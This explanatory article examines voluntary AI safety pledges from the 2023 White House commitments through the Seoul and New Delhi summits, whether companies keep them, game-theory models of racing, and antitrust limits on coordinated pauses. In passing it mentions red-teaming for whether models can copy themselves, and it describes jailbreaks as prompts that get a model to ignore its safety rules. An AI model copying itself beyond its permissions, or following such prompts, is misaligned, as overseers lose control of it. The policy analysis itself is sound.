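# Voluntary AI safety pledges at international summits, and whether companies keep them

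## What counts as a pledge and what counts as keeping it

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a company's public promise to test, protect or report on its AI systems in specific ways, and it sets no legal penalty for breaking it. Seven companies made the first joint set of pledges to the White House in July 2023. Companies made more at international summits in Seoul in 2024 and New Delhi in 2026, and six companies signed another set at the White House in September 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes much of global AI policy as relying on such promises, with the European Union's AI Act as the clear exception.

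Whether companies keep their pledges is only partly a question of fact. Some pledges are worded so loosely that no company could break them, and others describe things the signers were already doing. A company can keep either kind of pledge without changing anything.

### Who takes part

Governments host the summits, sign their own statements and usually announce what the companies have promised. The most important companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Other companies have signed too, including Adobe and the chip designer Nvidia, which joined the White House pledges of 2023, and Samsung, which signed at Seoul.

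Government institutes do some of the outside testing. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the first summit. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a shift in such institutes' work towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The institutes have relied on companies for access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave the American institute access under memoranda of understanding.

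The summits form a series, with a new host each time.

| Summit | Place | Date | Main company document |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, UK | 1–2 November 2023 | No joint document; four developers agreed to testing before release |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies at first) |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, France | February 2025 | No new joint safety pledge |
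| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (13 companies) |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Not yet known |

The Bletchley entry comes from Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records names added to the Seoul list after the summit, as late as February 2025. The Geneva dates are from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Neither White House pledge is part of the summit series. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signers of the 2026 pledge as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI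 and xAI.

### Four kinds of text

News coverage of summits tends to conflate documents that bind different parties, or nobody. At New Delhi, for instance, governments endorsed one text and companies another, but the Indian government also announced the companies' text (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

A declaration is a joint statement, usually by governments, that records shared aims and creates no legal duty. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), leaders "affirm our common dedication to fostering international cooperation" on AI. In the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), the participants say they believe that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Because that sentence expresses a belief, no one could show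 that a government had breached it.

A joint company commitment is a voluntary commitment that several companies make in the same words. Examples include the White House pledges and the company documents from Seoul and New Delhi. Each signer is responsible only for its own conduct, and the shared wording lets readers compare companies.

A safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares several of these. The frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must respond in a stated way. They call for tests of whether a model is getting close to a threshold, tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and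 limits on release. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards fall short. A joint commitment can lead to a framework, as when the Seoul signatories each promised to publish one, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, but each company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

A law applies to a company whether or not the company has signed anything, and a court or regulator can enforce it.

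*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) breaks the legal character of a rule into three parts. Obligation is whether the rule is legally binding, precision is how unambiguously it defines the required conduct, and delegation is whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three, but the parts can vary separately. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding yet moderately precise. The paper also separates a rule's content from its legal form, so a non-binding declaration could have the same content as a statute. The paper is about states, but these distinctions also apply to companies. A company's pledge is not legally binding, but its drafters can still make it as precise as they like and have a third party check it,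 so if the pledge is vague, it is because they left it that way.

### Unity and agreement

Daily Excelsior's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) describes Prime Minister Narendra Modi posing for a group photograph at New Delhi with the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and the chief AI officer of Meta. The photograph is an example of symbolic unity, a visible sign of agreement that changes nobody's obligations. A list of signatories is another. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 and signed the New Delhi one a year later. Neither text created a duty, so neither the refusal nor the signature altered what any company had to do, though the switch may still reflect the diplomatic mood.

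A substantive agreement requires a party to do something it would not otherwise do, in terms others can check. The first half of that definition comes from political science. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the need for such a measure with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and in a rival district that made no cuts. She hears few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

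Companies also choose which pledges to sign and have a say in the wording beforehand. A company may have kept all its pledges only because it picked easy ones.

### Compliance and effect

A company complies with a pledge if it does what the pledge commits it to do, whether or not the pledge was the reason. The pledge's effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pledge. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000) makes this distinction for treaties in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, and his best example is whaling. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted anyway. The quotas therefore changed almost nothing, even though compliance was nearly perfect (the Soviet Union, which falsified its figures, may have gone well over).

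One of the 2023 White House pledges had no effect on some of the companies that kept it. The companies promised to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for audio and images that their systems generate. Wang and colleagues later scored 16 signatories on what they had made public, and this pledge got the highest score of the eight, with 14 companies receiving full marks. But only eight of the 16 made models that produce audio or images. The other eight had nothing to mark, so they complied fully on the day they signed.

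The choice of a starting point can have the same effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, countries measured their emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's economy had collapsed in the meantime, and *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* notes that the country had therefore made huge reductions before the treaty required any.

A pledge can also change behavior without being kept. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet limits still seem to slow traffic. Raustiala points to Montana, which for a time in the 1990s replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the opening months, the share of drivers going above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent, though most of them came from out of state, perhaps drawn by the new rule. Similarly, an AI company that promises a safety report within 30 days of each release but publishes after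 60 has broken its pledge, but the pledge still had an effect if the company would otherwise have published nothing.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly from what the parties were doing when they signed, or from the trend at the time. For an AI pledge, one can also compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, but this comparison is weak because a company that already intended to take the pledged action has the least reason to refuse. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after a pledge, in which each company states what it did and whether it acted differently because of the pledge.

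### Five questions for any pledge

Five questions bring most of this to bear on a particular text:

1. Is the action specific?
2. Is it dated?
3. Can outsiders check it?
4. Does it cost the signer anything?
5. What follows a breach?

Vague wording makes pledges hard to score, even for careful readers. Two researchers on Wang's team independently scored each company against 30 phrases from the White House text. They made 480 judgments each and disagreed on about a quarter of them. The team attributed this largely to ambiguous wording and to the uneven detail in companies' documents. The phrase "protecting children", for example, could cover anything from filtering a model's output to keeping young users away from it.

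A date turns "not yet" into "late". Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say that the work is under way.

Someone outside the company needs access to the evidence to check whether it kept a pledge, but the evidence need not be public. For example, a testing institute can confirm in private that a company's security is sound when publishing the details would help a thief. A missing document therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public evidence, and they accept that some companies may have done the work without disclosing it.

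Keeping a pledge may mean spending money, accepting delay or giving up secrecy, and this burden should be measured against the company's existing practice. Every company in Wang's study kept its promise to report its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway, so the promise probably required nothing extra of them.

Scholars disagree most about breach. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of international law, held that states mostly keep treaties without being threatened, and that lapses should usually be resolved through consultation. Downs and colleagues reply that the record looks good because most treaties demand little, and that deeper agreements need stronger punishment to hold. If they are right, a pledge that demands a lot and carries no penalty for breach is the least likely to last. The White House accord of September 2026 carries no legal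 penalty, judging by the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). A company that breaches a voluntary text can still lose customers, staff or the goodwill of a government, but only if somebody notices the breach.

Two invented pledges illustrate these questions. In the vague one, a company promises to "prioritise rigorous testing of our most advanced models and work with governments on safety". In the exact one, it promises to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to every new flagship model at least 30 days before release, starting on 1 March. It also promises that the institute may publish the date access began, and that if the company releases a model early, it will take the model offline until the 30 days have passed.

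| Question | Vague pledge | Exact pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | No. Any amount of testing could pass as rigorous | Yes. Access, for a named institute, to each new flagship model |
| Dated? | No | Yes. From 1 March, and 30 days before each release |
| Checkable? | No. The company is the only judge | Yes. The institute has its own record of the date |
| Costly? | Not visibly | Up to 30 days' delay per model; nothing if the company waits that long already |
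| After a breach? | Nothing, since nobody could establish one | The model goes offline, if the company honours that part too |

Suppose that two companies sign the exact pledge. One has always given the institute 35 days and continues to do so, so it complies every time but the pledge has no effect. The other used to give five days and now gives 20, so it breaches the pledge with every release, yet the institute has 15 more days with each of its models than before. A scorecard of kept promises would rightly rank the first company higher on compliance, but anyone judging whether the pledge was worth having needs to know its effect on what companies do.

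The exact pledge also has a gap, because it obliges the company to wait but not to act on what the institute finds. If the testers report on day ten that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the company can wait the remaining 20 days, release the model unchanged and still keep its pledge.

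## What game theory and earlier industries predicted

A company that keeps a demanding pledge risks falling behind a rival that breaks it. Economists had studied this problem for decades before AI companies began signing joint pledges in 2023, and other industries had tried to solve it with voluntary codes. The research and the results of those codes suggest that companies will keep pledges that demand little of them, but that more demanding pledges need someone to check on the signers and a penalty for cheating.

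### A game of two companies

Suppose two AI companies each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to rush. A careful company finishes its safety tests before releasing a model, and a rushing company does not. The table gives one company's payoff, which combines its profit with the expected cost of accidents. The same payoffs apply to its rival.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
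|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both companies prefer being careful together, for a payoff of 4 each, to rushing together, for 2 each. If both rush anyway, the result is a coordination failure, meaning that all parties end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. How easily they can avoid this depends on the payoff a company gets from rushing while its rival is careful.

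Suppose a company that rushes alone gets 3, and let p be the probability that its rival is careful. A careful company gets 4 if its rival is also careful and 0 otherwise, so it averages 4p. A company that rushes gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 otherwise, so it averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful will therefore rush, even if both would rather be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by switching on its own.

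The game changes if a company that rushes alone gets 5, perhaps because the first company to market keeps most of the customers. Rushing then earns 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 0 against a rushing one, so each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Trust doesn't help, because a company will rush even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both companies end up with 2.

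A penalty can keep both companies careful. If an inspector catches a rushing company with probability d and the company then loses F, rushing against a careful rival earns 5 − dF on average. Each company earns 4 when both are careful, so mutual care holds only if dF is at least 1. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4, which is everything a company earns from mutual care, and halving that chance doubles the penalty required.

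An expected penalty of 1 is only the bare minimum. If its rival rushes, a company gets 2 − 1 = 1 by rushing too and 0 by being careful, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to rush. The expected penalty has to reach 2 before care is at least as good whatever the rival does. With a 25 percent chance of detection, that means a penalty of 8.

Trust is also harder with more companies. Suppose, in the version where the lone rusher gets 3, that a single rusher leaves every careful company with nothing. A company then has reason to be careful only if it thinks the probability that *all* its rivals will be careful is above 2/3. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be more than 92 percent likely to be careful. With 15 rivals, as among the original Seoul signatories, the figure is 97 percent.

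### Racing to build AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that many developers would prefer safer development than competition allows, and named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust between companies, which is a high p in the game above. The other four are payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating (the 4), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0), a small gain for one that cheats alone (the 3 or 5), and a large shared loss if everyone cheats (the 2). When the lone rusher gets 3, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in cooperation's favor lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. A company can therefore make cooperation easier without persuading anyone that it is trustworthy, for example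 by reducing what a careful company loses when a rival rushes.

They also asked why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for much of the harm that unsafe products do. AI companies had weaker incentives of this kind. Customers could not easily judge a model's safety, many of the people harmed would not be customers, and a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns.

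The argument assumes that coming first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also mostly treat companies as pure profit-seekers, not because they believe this but to study a bad case. They warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies come to expect each other to act this way.

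*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

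Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

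With two teams, enmity between them (e) set at 1, and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) also set at 1, each team settles on a safety level (s) of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Raising μ also lowers the chance of disaster.

Teams' knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. If the two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know their own capabilities, or know both, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when teams knew nothing about capabilities, but which kind of knowledge raised it more depended on the level of enmity. More teams usually mean more danger, but if teams know only their own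 capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the weak teams are the ones that take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

This complicates the case for pledges that ask companies to report what their AI systems can do, since rivals also learn from the reports how close the race is. But the model leaves out most of what a pledge could change. Its teams race only once, and they cannot inspect one another's precautions or punish a team that cuts them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust needed to reach one.

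### When a promise is enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, is not bound by it, and no one can verify it. A voluntary pledge with no penalty and no inspection comes close to this. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still have value. If two people want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, the other can believe her, because she has no reason to lie and will want to go there once he believes her.

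They distinguish two properties of her message. It is self-committing because, if he believes it, she has a reason to do what she said. It is self-signaling because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither property. A company that gets 5 by rushing alone wants its rival to expect it to be careful, but would rush whether or not the rival believed it.

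Theorists disagree about how much promises help in the stag hunt. If a company promises care and its rival believes the promise, the company does best by keeping it, because it gets 4 for being careful and 3 for rushing. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a company planning to rush would make the same promise, because it gets 3 if the rival is careful and only 2 if the rival rushes. He concluded that an agreement in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

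Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. In each round of the main treatment, one player in each pair marked an intended move on paper, the other read the message, and then both chose. Partners changed each round and stayed anonymous. In stag hunts, both players made the cooperative choice 86 percent of the time with a message and 16 percent without. In the version with the same 2/3 threshold as the game above, the figures were 84 and 21 percent.

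In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings and kept the promise in seven. Both players cooperated in only two pairings.

The order of message and move also mattered. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, both players cooperated in only 38 percent of stag hunts, though the rate varied widely between groups. An AI company that has already scheduled a release when it signs a safety pledge is in a similar position, so its promise probably deserves less trust than one made while its plans are still open.

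Another experiment, reported in Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000), was less encouraging. Both players sent messages at once, which is closer to a joint signing, and the results supported Aumann. According to Charness, players announced the cooperative move 81 percent of the time but made it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when they could not communicate. Charness used the same payoffs in Barcelona but let only one side send a message, and both players cooperated in 84 percent of cases. The gap may be due to the two-way messages or to differences between the students.

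In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, a player who made the risk-free choice earned the same whatever the partner did, so misleading the partner brought no gain. Two-way messages raised mutual cooperation from 0 to 90 percent. Cutting the lone rusher's payoff from 3 to 2 would give the AI game the same structure and also lower the required trust.

These percentages may not apply to companies. The students earned about ten dollars each and had no reputation to protect, while a frontier developer has a lot of money and its reputation at stake. It is also hard to tell which game the companies are in. In either one, a company can honestly say that it would prefer everyone to be careful, so such statements do not show which game it is.

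### Why deep agreements are rare

In a repeated game, the parties can punish cheating themselves by withdrawing their cooperation later. Downs and colleagues worked out how much cooperation such threats can support. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a set number of periods.

A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of only two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to get longer. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the model's payoffs and on a 5 percent discount on each future period, but the pattern matters more for pledges than the exact number. States that cannot or will not punish each other must settle for shallow agreements, which they will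 comply with almost perfectly.

Their evidence from real treaties mostly fits. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers near its existing level, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

The best precedent for AI is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Scholars who play down punishment had credited transparency. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing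 its operator about $20,000 a day. Both sides seem partly right, because a tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the change raised both the chance of detection and the penalty.

Arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are an exception. They made deep cuts, including about 40 percent of the warheads they covered, without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system makes these cuts look deeper than they were. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they object that governments know something about penalties and do not know how to produce these other changes deliberately.

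The same reasoning suggests a trade-off between how many parties sign a text and how much it demands. If some members will often be tempted to cheat, the group can either lower its terms to suit them or leave them out and enforce stricter terms among the rest. This might explain why many demanding regimes have few members, though Downs and colleagues write that "we do not know" whether states really face that choice.

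An AI safety agreement can hurt the companies that sign it if a frontier developer stays out, because that developer can rush and take their customers. A trade agreement, by contrast, can benefit its members even while outsiders keep their tariffs. A safety agreement among a few companies would probably work best if only those companies can build the most capable models, or if the promised precautions do not slow them much.

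### Two industries that tried

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed over the preceding decade, partly because a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures for companies to set up but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the grade. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

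King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. To compare different kinds of plants, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are, then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than that counted as dirty for its type.

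Companies with dirtier plants, large companies and well-known companies were more likely to be members. After joining, members showed no sign of improving faster than other companies, and in some of the analyses they improved significantly more slowly. The finding of slower improvement is shaky because it disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test had little data, since it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

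Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison group. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but the members did not. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox attribute the poor result to opportunism. A company could join for its reputation and then do little, because outsiders could not easily tell members apart. The industry later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification.

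Self-regulation worked better in nuclear power, where operators regulate themselves partly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses their plants. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of an operator to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

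The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced the economic competition between them. A company that rushed ahead alone had less to gain and faced a real penalty. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard, so it shares only some of these advantages.

### Competition law

Antitrust law helps explain why Responsible Care was so lenient, since it often restricts how far members of an industry can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. AI companies have a further problem, because some of the most important safety promises are to hold back products. Farrell and Rabin's example of cheap talk between rival firms, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," is an invitation to form a cartel, and two AI companies agreeing to pause would be making much the same bargain.

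Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. They ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way. The question became more pressing in 2026, when leading developers called for more coordination on the pace of frontier development (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

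Felstead examines the legal risk of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models. They resume when they meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic argues, however, that a company pausing alone would only change who leads. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, and a formal agreement between the companies is riskiest of all. A plaintiff would use the same features that would keep companies to a pause, such as commitments, inspection and consequences for cheating, to prove that they had agreed to restrict output.

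A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, given the scale of the risks, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

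It is uncertain how much antitrust law deters companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty, and quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help. But competition alone could explain why each company kept its unreleased models from its main competitor. Just Security reported in 2026 that antitrust fears were keeping American companies from working together against rivals who copy their models. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had already described the three companies sharing information about such copying. Fear of antitrust law evidently does not prevent all cooperation, but sharing information about a common threat is very different from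 agreeing to delay products.

Article 101(1) of the European Union's governing treaty contains a similar prohibition, but Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that bring technical or economic progress. To qualify, the companies must give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, applies these rules to cooperation between AI developers and suggests ways to reduce the conflicts it finds.

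American proposals range from guidance to new statutes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors on 23 February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, urged them in its submission to ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, not merely whether competitors are coordinating. New guidance could set out when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to safety work, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that Congress create safe harbours for safety collaboration, or an exemption modelled on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information.

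Few of these proposals would clearly cover a pause. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) looks more broadly at joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, which are easier to defend because they need not keep anything off the market. Felstead's cleanest solution for a pause is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies obeying a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Felstead also opposes any general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

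## 2023: the White House commitments and Bletchley Park

None of the eight commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 required anyone to delay or withhold a model. This avoided the antitrust problem of a joint pause, but it also left out the most burdensome requirement a safety pledge can include. At Bletchley Park that November, governments and companies discussed a more demanding measure, government tests of new models before release. They did not make clear who had promised what, and people were still arguing about it the following year.

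### The eight commitments

The first signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to a three-page White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The table shows the part of each commitment that an outsider could most easily check, and the average score that Wang and colleagues later gave the signers. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.

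| Commitment | Most checkable part | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models inside and outside the company | Tests in five named areas of risk | 35% |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | Membership of a forum on safety standards | 53% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Limits on staff access; a programme to detect insider threats | 17% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | A bounty or prize that covers AI systems | 34% |
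| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | A watermark or record of origin, and a tool to detect it | 92% |
| 6. Report capabilities, limits and risks | A public report on each significant new model | 64% |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Almost nothing | 55% |
| 8. Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | Almost nothing | 35% |

The sixth commitment is the most specific. It says companies should publish reports covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone can check whether a report exists and covers these topics. Companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, but each company decides for itself which findings to withhold on those grounds.

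Most of the other commitments are weakened by their wording. Companies promised to watermark the output of systems introduced after they had developed a watermark, but set no date for developing one. They promised a programme against insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", so a company with lax security everywhere could keep the promise. For red-teaming, they agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas, including whether a model can copy itself, but did not commit to a specific amount of testing or to any response if a test went badly. The eighth commitment is largely a promise to keep developing frontier AI and put it to good use.

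Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

The scope was also unclear. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, these commitments covered almost every later flagship model. But if the frontier moved with each release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to red-team its models.

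Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Unlike the first group's commitments, theirs covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, according to Wang and colleagues. This rule brought in companies well behind the frontier, but it still left out cheaper, weaker models that might reach far more people. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

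The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the text "only a first step" towards binding obligations. President Biden later took a second step with an executive order on AI, but the government rescinded it and left the voluntary commitments in place.

### What 16 companies could show

The first checks came after one year. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies gave evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, rewarding outside reports or publishing.

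In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, all had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment was worded so loosely that such a bounty "arguably complies". Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

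Wang and colleagues went much further than either. They used their 30 phrases from the White House text as indicators, two to seven per commitment, and gave each company one point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They read blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They stopped at 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, to judge each company on material it had chosen to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

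The averages in the paper's several versions range from 52 to 54 percent. The latest is an abridged version in the October 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Its results section gives a mean of 53.3 percent and a median of 50 percent, as does the longer September 2025 preprint.

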